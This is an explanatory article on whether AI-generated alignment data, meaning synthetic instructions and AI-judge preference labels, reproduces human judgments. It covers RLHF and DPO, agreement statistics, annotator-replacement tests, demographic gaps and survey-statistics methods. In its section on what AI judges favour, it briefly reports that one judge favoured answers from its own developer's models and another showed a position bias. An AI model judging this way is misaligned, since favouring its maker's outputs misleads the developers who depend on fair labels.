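# Checking that synthetic alignment data preserves what matters from human judgments

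## What is synthetic alignment data, and what could it lose from human judgments?

Developers use alignment data to turn a pretrained language model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that answers the way people want. The data comes in two main forms. Instruction data pairs prompts with example answers for the model to imitate. Preference data gives two answers to each prompt, with a preference label that records which one a judge found better. People used to write the answers and give the labels. In synthetic alignment data, a language model does some or all of that work, usually because human annotation is slow and expensive. The savings are worthwhile only if the generated judgments preserve what the developer wanted from the human ones.

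### How the data trains a model

Developers use instruction data for supervised fine-tuning, in which they adjust the model's parameters so that, given the prompt, each successive word of the example answer becomes more probable. If the examples hedge, the model learns to hedge. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that this method is limited because tone, politeness and harmlessness seldom have one correct answer, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

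Comparisons therefore drive the next stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they first train a reward model, a network that gives a score $r(x,y)$ to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

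The left side is the probability that a judge picks the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.41 gives 60%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The probability depends only on the gap, so the scores have no natural zero. The developer fits the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

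Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The best possible model under that penalised objective has a known form, which lets one write the reward as a ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a single loss to minimise, the DPO loss, written here with the terms grouped by model:

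$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_0$ a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ a setting that controls how closely the trained model stays to that copy. Training raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with larger steps where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The formula has no term for who supplied the label, so the same label changes the parameters equally whether it comes from a person or an AI judge (a language model prompted to compare or score answers). The model therefore learns any systematic difference between AI and human labels without correction.

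### How models came to supply it

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), an early case of synthetic instruction data, started from 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote. In each round, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by humans and two generated, and prompted it for new ones. GPT-3 then filled in inputs and outputs, and a filter removed near-duplicates. The result was 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. When one of the researchers checked a random 200, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had an acceptable output and 54% were sound in every field. Training on this flawed data still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unseen tasks, close to the 40.8 of a model that OpenAI had trained with human annotation.

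Generated preference labels also date from December 2022. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with generated ones but kept human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers had written the prompts while trying to bait a model into harmful replies. A model criticised and revised its own answers to these prompts. Later, a model picked the better of two answers according to a principle from a short written list. Training on such labels became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) then found that RLAIF performed comparably to training on human labels in summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. This result compares the finished models, which can perform equally well even if the labels used to train them differ on many individual pairs.

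Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, describe training two Japanese language models with the help of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For most of the instruction data, gpt-oss-120b wrote the reasoning and the final answer. It also graded those answers on five dimensions, and the developers kept only the ones with full marks on all five. For a set of safety prompts, however, they kept the original answers and generated only the reasoning. For the preference data, the developers sampled four answers to each prompt from the model in training, had gpt-oss-120b score them, and paired the highest scorer with the lowest. On most prompts the scale ran from 1 to 10, and they kept a pair only if the better answer scored above 6 and led by at least 2 points. This procedure produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger, and included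 no human comparison of answers.

The mix of human and synthetic data varies. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that its model Claude uses a written constitution to produce training conversations, answers and rankings of answers, but the system card for Claude Opus 5, from later that year, still lists preference selection among the jobs of Anthropic's crowd workers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a well-known human preference dataset, but leaves the human labels out of training and uses an open reward model for all scoring. Developers sometimes choose synthetic data for reasons other than cost. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using human-written refusals as the preferred answers to unsafe requests. The model assigned low probability to their wording, and training towards it inflated the refusal rate and damaged other skills, so the developers switched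 to refusals the model had generated.

### Partially and fully synthetic data

Survey statisticians distinguish partially synthetic data, in which generated values replace some entries in real records, from fully synthetic data, in which a model generates every record. Alignment data can be classified the same way, by whether a person or a model supplied the prompt, the answers and the label.

Even in the classic human preference datasets, a model wrote both answers and a crowdworker only compared them. Those answers don't replace a person's contribution, because they are the items being judged, like the photographs in a survey that asks people to rate photographs. In instruction data, however, the answer is the person's contribution, and a generated answer replaces it.

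*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a pure case of the second kind. One model adopts a persona, writes a prompt, writes two answers and picks the better one. The default dataset has 60,000 examples.

| Prompt | Answers | Label | Kind of data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Model | Person | Human preference data | Helpfulness comparisons in Bai and colleagues |
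| Person | Model | Model | Partially synthetic | Harmlessness comparisons in Bai and colleagues |
| Person | Model, replacing a person | None | Partially synthetic | Hand-written Japanese prompts with new answers in Liu, Kawahara and colleagues |
| Model | Model | None | Fully synthetic | Generated tasks in Wang and colleagues |
| Model | Model | Model | Fully synthetic | Self-judged pairs in Yin and colleagues |

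Real datasets often fit more than one row. The LLM-jp-4 preference pairs, for example, use some prompts that people wrote and many that models wrote. The class still matters for checking. If the data is partially synthetic, one can ask people to judge the same answers to the same real prompts and compare the labels one by one. The same comparison is possible with fully synthetic data, but it doesn't show whether anyone would send such prompts. Yin and colleagues found that their generated prompts led to a 16.46% better win rate than prompts from an existing dataset, but a model did the judging, and the result doesn't show whether the prompts cover what users ask. The class also determines which rule a survey statistician would use to combine several synthetic datasets into one estimate.

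### What a copy may lose

The most basic information in a set of human judgments is which answer more people prefer. If the synthetic data reverses that preference, training pushes the model toward the answer fewer people prefer.

Synthetic data can preserve which answer most people prefer but lose how divided they are. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer the first answer, and an AI judge picks that answer every time. The 60–40 split has become 100–0, which no finite gap in scores can fit under the Bradley-Terry formula. Filtering can also hide division. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues drop pairs with close scores, perhaps for good training reasons, but this removes the cases on which people would probably split, so the remaining data can no longer show how common those cases were. How divided people are also differs from how strongly each person feels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*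 (2026) notes that a single choice between two answers may conceal strength of feeling, even when a person makes the choice.

Groups of people may also differ in their preferences. An overall 60% could mean 60% in every group, or 80% in one half of the population and 40% in the other, where the majority has the opposite preference. The standard reward model assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that ignoring their differences can bias the reward and produce a model poorly suited to the intended population. They point to PRISM, a dataset of judgments from 1,500 people in 75 countries, which records who each participant is so that such differences stay visible. An AI judge's labels have no age, country or religion attached, so the data can't be used to compare groups unless the developer prompts for particular ones.

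Synthetic judgments can also match human choices overall while depending on different features of the answers. Two judges may both pick the cautious answer 60% of the time, one because it is more accurate and the other because it is longer. A model trained on the second judge's choices learns to write longer answers. The LLM-jp-4 developers were concerned enough about length that they discarded every pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

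Rare but important cases are the easiest to lose without noticing. A message from someone who has taken an overdose may be one prompt in thousands. Safety prompts with their original answers make up about 0.2% of LLM-jp-4's instruction data by length, even after the developers repeated them sixteen times. An AI judge could get every such case wrong and barely change an average over the whole dataset.

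### Choosing the estimand

To measure what synthetic data loses from human judgments, researchers have to specify which quantity about those judgments the data should reproduce. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand. An example is "the share of this service's adult users who would choose the cautious answer, averaged over the medical questions they sent last month." "Human preferences about caution" is too vague to be an estimand because it doesn't fix the people, the prompts, or the number to be calculated. Changing the people to doctors, or giving more weight to questions where a mistake could be fatal, gives a different estimand with a different true value, so the same synthetic dataset can reproduce one and miss the other.

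Researchers can use statistical theory to assess how well data estimates a chosen quantity, but not to decide which quantity to estimate. Liu, Shi and Sun list several possible targets for RLHF and leave the choice open: average preferences, subgroup preferences, compromises between groups, and objectives with explicit fairness constraints. Targeting the average lets a large group outvote a small one, while targeting subgroups requires deciding which groups count. Bai and colleagues argue that developers cannot avoid choosing some set of principles, even if it stays hidden, and admit that they chose their own in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes.

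Their work also raises an objection to preserving human judgments. In an earlier project, their crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant was evasive. The researchers wanted to remove that trait, so a faithful copy of the old labels would have been a failure. More generally, a good AI judge could be more careful than a hurried crowdworker, so its departures from human labels can sometimes be improvements. But counting them as improvements changes the estimand, for example to what experts would choose after checking the facts. Someone still has to collect a sample of those expert judgments to tell improvement from error.

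### A running example

Suppose a developer has 50,000 pairs of answers to health questions. In each pair, one answer is cautious, with warnings and advice to see a doctor, and the other is direct. An AI judge labels all 50,000 pairs. People also label a random validation sample of 500 of them, with one person labeling each pair.

| | AI picks cautious | AI picks direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
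| Human picks cautious | 52% (260 pairs) | 8% (40) | 60% (300) |
| Human picks direct | 17% (85) | 23% (115) | 40% (200) |
| Total | 69% (345) | 31% (155) | 100% (500) |

People prefer the cautious answer in 60% of pairs and the AI judge prefers it in 69%, so both favor caution overall. But they disagree on 25% of pairs. The shares differ by only 9 points because the disagreements partly cancel out. In 17% of pairs the AI judge chose caution and the person didn't, and in 8% the reverse happened. If each had been 12.5%, the AI judge would have matched the human share exactly while still disagreeing with a quarter of the human labels. The AI judge also disagrees more often when the person chose the direct answer (85 of 200 pairs, or 42.5%) than when the person chose caution (40 of 300, or 13%).

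If we treat every pair as the same choice between caution and directness, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the 60% share for caution in the human labels into a score gap of 0.41, and the 69% share in the AI labels into a gap of 0.80. A reward model fitted to the AI labels would therefore value caution about twice as highly as one fitted to the human labels.

We can't tell from the table whether the 25% disagreement is bad, because it doesn't show how often people disagree with one another. Suppose first that all people would agree on every pair. Then the AI judge gets one pair in four wrong. Now suppose instead that people split 75–25 on every pair, that the majority favours caution on 70% of the pairs, and that the AI judge always picks the majority's answer. The expected table is then 52.5%, 7.5%, 17.5% and 22.5%, which matches the table above to within half a point. In this second case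 the judge never misreads the majority, but it exaggerates the overall preference for caution because it treats every 75–25 split as unanimous. A developer who cares only about the majority on each pair should reject the labels in the first case and accept them in the second. One human label per pair isn't enough to tell which case applies, so several people need to judge the same pairs.

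## How closely do AI preference labels match human ones?

How well AI labels match human ones depends on both how often the AI judge disagrees with people and which answers it favours when it does. If its errors consistently favour one kind of answer, the reward model learns a wrong preference. Random errors mostly weaken the preference it should learn.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. In the running example, the AI judge and the human annotator both picked caution on 52% of pairs and both picked directness on 23%, so raw agreement is 0.75.

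Some of that agreement could be luck. The AI judge picks caution 69% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. If each handed out labels at those rates without reading the answers, both would still pick caution on 0.69 × 0.60 = 41.4% of pairs and directness on 0.31 × 0.40 = 12.4%, which makes 53.8% in all. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the annotators cover. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance:

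$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.538}{1 - 0.538} \approx 0.46$$

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Correcting for chance matters most when the labels are lopsided. If people picked the more cautious response in 90% of pairs, an AI judge that always picked it would have a raw agreement of 0.90 but a kappa of 0.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares AI judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement for GPT-5-Thinking and about 64% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. More of Gemini-2.5-Pro's agreement could therefore come from favouring the side the experts usually took.

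### Agreement between people as the yardstick

We can't tell from either number what a good score would be, because people also disagree with one another. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), annotators who compared the persuasiveness of two arguments agreed with each other only 56% of the time, not far above chance. The AI judge matched their majority vote 72% of the time. A majority vote is steadier than one person's label, so it is fairer to compare the judge's 72% with how often the average annotator sided with the majority, which was lower, at about 65%.

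*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) describes a similar check on a more clear-cut task, deciding whether a model's response breaks a given rule. Six people labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each one. The kappa between the AI judge and the people was within 0.05 of the kappa between the people. At least on some tasks, an AI judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other.

### The alternative annotator test

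Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a formal procedure with a yes-or-no answer.

1. At least three people and the AI judge label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person, $j$, aside. For each item, the AI judge scores the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as it did. Person $j$ gets a score in the same way.
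3. The researcher computes $\rho_j^f$, the share of items on which the AI judge's score is at least as high as the person's, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which the person's is at least as high as the AI judge's. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ lets the AI judge fall slightly short because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when it would replace crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
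5. The researcher repeats this for every person and adjusts the p-values, so that running several related tests doesn't produce too many false passes.
6. If the AI judge passes against at least half of the people, the test supports using it in their place.

To compare AI judges with each other, Calderon and colleagues average $\rho_j^f$ over the human annotators. This average is the probability that the AI judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator.

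The procedure can distinguish between the two situations that the running example did not resolve. The table below gives the expected results if three people judge every pair, and also includes an AI judge whose labels vary from pair to pair exactly as a person's would.

| Situation | Two people agree | AI judge agrees with a person | $\rho^f$ | $\rho^h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People unanimous, AI judge wrong on a quarter of pairs | 100% | 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
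| People split 75–25, AI judge always picks the majority's answer | 62.5% | 75% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| People split 75–25, AI judge's labels vary like a person's | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

When people are unanimous, the AI judge trails by 0.25, more than even the allowance for experts, so it fails. When people split, an AI judge that always picks the majority's answer passes easily, while one that reproduces human variation only ties and needs the allowance to pass. The test therefore favors always choosing the majority's answer over reproducing human disagreement. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that, for categorical labels, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority vote. They suggest changes for subjective tasks and call for other methods to check whether a judge can represent a range of opinions.

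The study tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. None passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared two chatbots' conversations. GPT-4o failed there even though it matched the experts' majority on 68% of items, while pairs of experts agreed on 66%. Each expert judged 82 items on average and each item had about two experts, so the test usually compared the AI judge and the excluded expert against a single other label. GPT-4o may have failed either because there was too little data or because it judged poorly.

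Preference datasets often have this problem, because many people each label a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that doesn't need the same people throughout. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, replaces one with the AI label and measures how the agreement among the three changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of annotators. A judge passes if the test rules out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%.

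Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. The task mattered more than the prompt. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, human agreement was only 0.28. Replacing a human label with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while using one from Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12. Most datasets that compared generated outputs, many of them images or speech, had human agreement below 0.2. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test at that level, since below 0.1 even a judge that labels at random can pass.

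### What AI judges favour

Two AI judges that agree with human labels equally often can push a trained model in different directions. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) looked for features on which AI judges and people differ, without choosing candidate features in advance. They took 27,734 pairs of answers from three human preference datasets, Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, and removed prompts with an objectively correct answer. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then picked the better answer in each pair.

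The models matched the human choice 68% to 70.5% of the time and matched each other about 82% of the time. This gap doesn't prove that the models share a bias, because three judges that always picked the answer most people prefer would agree with each other completely and still differ from many individual people.

The analysis of features is more informative. Wedgwood and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair of answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few active features, to reduce these differences to 32 features. GPT-5.1 wrote a description of each feature from five strong examples, and a smaller model checked the description on 100 more. Eighteen descriptions passed this check. For each of those 18 features, the researchers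 estimated how much it raised an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

All three judges favoured answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. Judges and people both preferred answers that emphasised emotion and empathy to answers that emphasised personal growth and resilience, but the judges' preference was at least seven percentage points stronger. The judges also differed from one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 penalised carrying out a harmful request, rather than refusing it, by about six points more than people did. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured answers that took a personal stance without mentioning the limits of AI.

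Some differences between the AI and human labels were unrelated to what the answers recommended. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61% of the time, although the order was random and people chose it half the time. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did.

These findings leave much of the judges' behaviour unexplained. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all 32 features together, including the 14 without a reliable description, predicted the judges' choices with a score between 0.61 and 0.66. A model trained directly on those choices scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but few of its features had a reliable description.

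Agreement also depends on where the human preferences come from. On academic and legal advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 matched users' preferences only about 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On legal questions, it favoured formal processes over suggestions such as filing a lawsuit or buying surveillance equipment by about 16 points more than Reddit users did. But those users were reacting to comments in a public forum, where they also gave high ratings to automated replies that linked to other resources. Annotators asked to compare two answers carefully might choose differently.

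Adding more AI judges doesn't remove a bias they share. *LLMAdBench* (2026) is a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in AI answers, with a tie as a third option. The majority vote of eight AI judges matched the human label 48% to 50% of the time, less often than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences with DPO did.

### Whose judgments the labels follow

AI labels can match human ones well overall but still match some people's poorly. PRISM records who each participant is, but each conversation has a single participant, so no two people rate the same answers, and a difference between groups could come from what they asked about. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) describes an attempt to fill part of this gap by having outside raters score PRISM answers. People who read the text gave nearly the same average score as the original participants, while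 AI raters scored about 10 points higher. A uniform shift like that would cancel out when comparing two answers, so it needn't change any preference label.

Testing for group differences requires several people from each group to judge the same text. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, used 43,402 ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were recorded. They took the probability that each of 23 open-weight models gave to each point on the five-point scale, then measured how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match a group's actual ratings.

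With no demographic information in the prompt, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators. Instruction-tuned models matched Black annotators less closely than White ones, by an average amount equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one point on the rating scale. Gender made almost no difference. These results are only indirect evidence about preference labels because annotators rated single texts, and each text had about six ratings before annotators were divided into groups.

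A developer might try to correct this by telling the judge to answer as a member of a particular group. In instruction-tuned models, these prompts moved ratings further from those of Black, Asian and female annotators, most of all for offensiveness. Black annotators rated texts as slightly more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but telling the models to answer as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. The models seem to exaggerate real differences between groups and add false ones. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, came closer to every group's ratings when given that group's profile.

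Omar and colleagues found a similar problem in DICES-350, a dataset of safety judgments about chatbot conversations. Four AI judges passed the researchers' test when the human labels came from all annotators. When the researchers ran the test separately for each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx annotators.

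### How disagreement disappears

Besides losing a particular group, AI labels can lose the extent to which people are divided. One measure of division is normalised entropy. If a share $p_k$ of people choose option $k$ out of $K$ options, it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of a vote between two options runs from 0 bits, when everyone chooses the same option, to 1 bit, when the options tie. A 60–40 split gives 0.97, a 75–25 split 0.81 and a 90–10 split 0.47.

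Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, compared models' choices with those of 2,073 people who had chosen between visual designs, such as app layouts, in 78 tasks. They described each audience to GPT-4.1 and had it produce the choices of 20 simulated people at a time. The distributions of real and synthetic choices differed significantly in 44% of tasks, and the most popular design was the same in 53%. The other 56% of tasks can't all be counted as matches, because the studies averaged only about 70 participants and a significance test on so few people misses moderate differences. Average entropy was 0.93 for the synthetic choices and 0.86 for the real ones, so the model made people look more evenly divided than they were. With the newer GPT-5.2, the distributions differed in 38% of tasks and the most popular design was the same in 65%,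 though the change from 44% to 38% was too small to rule out chance.

When Kuric and colleagues had GPT-4.1 simulate one person at a time, it nearly eliminated the disagreement it had exaggerated when answering for a crowd. Entropy fell to 0.28, and the distributions differed in 91% of tasks. These tasks involved choosing between designs rather than judging answers to a prompt, but an AI judge that gives one label per pair works more like the simulation of individuals. Occhipinti and colleagues found a similar concentration with text, where ratings had an average entropy of 0.27 for instruction-tuned models and 0.92 for base models.

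Some models' outputs reflect whether a question is contested, but a pipeline that records only the preferred answer discards this information. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compares models with three annotators on questions that allow an "uncertain" answer, and finds that the models chose "uncertain" on the same dimensions as people. For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model chose "uncertain" where the person took a side. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, people agreed with each other more on prompts where AI ratings of the two answers were further apart.

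Developers often have the judge label each pair several times and keep the majority vote to make the label more stable. Suppose the judge has a 60% chance of picking the cautious answer each time it labels one of many similar pairs. The table shows the share of final labels that favour the cautious answer and the score gap a Bradley-Terry model would fit to them.

| Judgments per pair | Final labels for caution | Fitted score gap |
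|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.7 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.8 |

The judge is equally unsure in every row, but voting turns a slight preference into near-unanimity. Keeping the tally, such as 15 votes out of 25, would avoid this. But the tally only records how much the model's own output varies, which may have little to do with how people would split, so researchers still need to compare it with several human labels per pair.

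Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version of their test, in which a judge fails if it makes the labels noticeably less or more consistent. In their main results, 49 of the 71 judges that passed raised agreement above the human level. They take this as a sign that such a judge may be better than another annotator from the same pool, but it is a concern for a developer who wants to preserve disagreement among annotators.

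### When the human label is wrong

The comparisons so far treat human labels as the standard, but there are good reasons to doubt those labels. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive and how complex a model's answers were. Annotators noticed fewer factual errors when the answers sounded more assertive. An AI judge that caught the errors they missed would disagree with the human labels because its own judgments were more accurate.

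People with different backgrounds also give different labels. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of them. On the 2,885 comparisons where both the crowdworkers and the experts agreed among themselves, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Three open-weight AI judges matched the crowdworkers' majority label more often than the experts', by 4 to 7 points. A judge's measured agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans gave the labels.

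Jha's results don't show that the AI judges were more reliable than people. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the judges' preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When only the required reply format changed, one judge's labels matched its earlier ones just 47% of the time.

Noise in human labels can also make an AI judge look less accurate than it is. *The Biased Oracle* (2025), a small study of empathy in medical messages, reports larger gaps between model and human ratings where the human raters disagreed more. But with only four annotators, the human average is less reliable when they disagree more, so the gap would tend to be larger on those messages even if the model rated them well.

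Asking people to rate the same pair again after a few weeks helps to separate careless labels from real differences of opinion. Suppose people split 75–25 on a pair, so that two people chosen at random agree 62.5% of the time. If each person's choice is partly random, with a 75% chance of picking the majority's answer, a person's two answers will also match only 62.5% of the time. If instead a quarter of people firmly hold the minority view, nearly everyone will repeat their choice. Averaging the labels is sensible when choices are partly random, but it would erase a firmly held minority view.

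Repeated labelling can't detect an error that people make consistently, such as trusting a confident tone, so someone has to check the answers. In the running example, the developer could give experts the 125 pairs on which the AI judge and the human annotator differed, without revealing who chose what. Suppose the experts side with the AI judge on 60 of the 85 pairs where it chose caution, and on 10 of the 40 where it chose directness. Then the human label was wrong on 70 pairs and the AI label on 55. If the experts also confirmed all 375 labels on which the AI judge and the annotator had agreed, they would favour caution on 70% of the 500 pairs, compared with 69% for the AI judge and 60% for the annotators.

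Omar and colleagues point out that their test cannot detect errors that the AI judge and people share, and the same is true of any measure of agreement. Experts therefore also need to review a random sample of the pairs on which the AI judge and people agree. Several experts should assess each pair, since experts often disagree.

Omar and colleagues checked their test against correct answers on CIFAR-10H, a set of images with known labels. Of the combinations of model and prompt, eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Agreement was a good guide to accuracy there because the annotators were right 94% of the time. Preferences about caution have no known correct answers, and expert review supplies them only if the developer is trying to measure expert judgment. If the developer wants to know what the service's users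 prefer, and 60% of them favor a response, that figure isn't wrong just because 70% of experts favor it.

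## How do survey statisticians draw valid conclusions from synthetic data?

Measuring agreement requires human labels for the same items the AI judge labelled. Survey statisticians have worked on a harder case, in which the analyst has only synthetic records but wants to estimate something about real people and how far off that estimate could be. Government agencies created this problem when they began replacing survey records with simulated ones to protect privacy.

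### Why agencies release synthetic records

Statistical agencies collect information that outside researchers want to analyse, but they have an ethical and often a legal duty to protect respondents' identities and sensitive answers (Reiter, 2009, *Multiple Imputation for Disclosure Limitation*). Deleting names isn't enough, because an unusual combination of age, job and district can identify someone. Agencies have therefore capped high incomes, swapped values between people or added random noise. These changes can distort the relationships researchers want to study.

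In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that statistical agencies release simulated survey respondents instead of real ones. He had earlier developed multiple imputation, a way of filling in answers that people leave blank, and he extended it to people the survey had never contacted. The agency would treat everyone outside the sample as having left every question blank, fill in their answers from a model fitted to the real sample, and release a random sample of the completed population. It would repeat this several times and release every version. Drechsler and Haensch (2024), in *30 Years of Synthetic Data*, point out that the agency can generate answers for only the people in each new sample rather than the whole population.

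In the same journal issue, Roderick Little suggested keeping the original respondents and replacing only values that were sensitive or could identify someone. Rubin's proposal produces fully synthetic data, while Little's produces partially synthetic data. Little's version protects people less, but its quality depends less on the model because many values are still real.

The US Federal Reserve Board adopted partial synthesis in 1997, replacing some monetary values in its Survey of Consumer Finances. Statisticians didn't publish valid rules for analysing either kind of data until 2003. In 2007 the US Census Bureau released a synthetic version of a survey of income and benefits, with generated values for almost all of its more than 600 variables. The bureau's database of American businesses shows why an agency might accept the loss of quality. As Reiter recounts in *Synthetic Data*, a retrospective,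 the records came from tax files, and by law even the fact that a business had filed was confidential. The Census Bureau and the tax authority would release only a synthetic version to the public.

### Multiple imputation, step by step

Suppose an agency asks 1,000 randomly chosen adults whether they prefer cautious or direct medical advice, and 620 choose cautious. The agency then uses multiple imputation to produce synthetic answers in four steps.

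1. It fits a model to the human sample. This model has a single parameter, the share of all adults who prefer caution, and the best estimate is 0.62.
2. It draws a value for the parameter. A sample of 1,000 leaves the true share uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.015, so the agency picks a value at random from the posterior distribution, which gives more plausible values a higher chance. It might draw 0.61.
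3. It draws the answers. Each of 1,000 synthetic people has a 61% chance of preferring caution. By luck, 598 of them might do so, which makes the share in this dataset 0.598.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has $m$ datasets, with a new parameter value each time.

Real surveys have many variables, which the synthesiser usually generates in sequence. It might generate age first, then marital status given age, then the preference given both.

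An agency can also skip step 2 and use 0.62 every time. Klein, Zylstra and Sinha, in *Finite Sample Inference for Multiply Imputed Synthetic Data*, call this plug-in sampling and contrast it with drawing the parameters. Under plug-in sampling, the datasets differ only because of random variation in step 3, whereas drawing the parameters adds variation because the human sample leaves the true share uncertain.

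The analyst treats each dataset as if it were real. Dataset $i$ gives an estimate $q_i$, such as the share who prefer caution, and the usual formula gives its variance $u_i$, the square of its standard error. The analyst then calculates three quantities:

$$\bar q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m q_i, \qquad u = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m u_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^m (q_i-\bar q)^2$$

The combined estimate is $\bar q$. The mean within-dataset variance $u$ measures how uncertain each estimate would be if its dataset were real, and $b$ measures how much the estimates vary across datasets.

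### The three combining rules

How to turn $u$ and $b$ into a variance for $\bar q$ depends on what the generated values replaced.

| Kind of data | Estimated variance of $\bar q$ |
|---|---|
| Real data with missing answers filled in | $u + (1+1/m)\,b$ |
| Fully synthetic | $(1+1/m)\,b - u$ |
| Partially synthetic | $u + b/m$ |

Rubin's missing-data rule applies when, say, 200 of the 1,000 people skip the question. The term $u$ covers the uncertainty from asking only 1,000 people, which would remain even if everyone had answered. The term $b$ covers uncertainty about what the 200 would have said. It stays in the formula however many datasets the agency generates, because filling in the blanks again doesn't reveal the missing answers. The term $b/m$ covers the random error from averaging only $m$ datasets, and it shrinks as $m$ grows.

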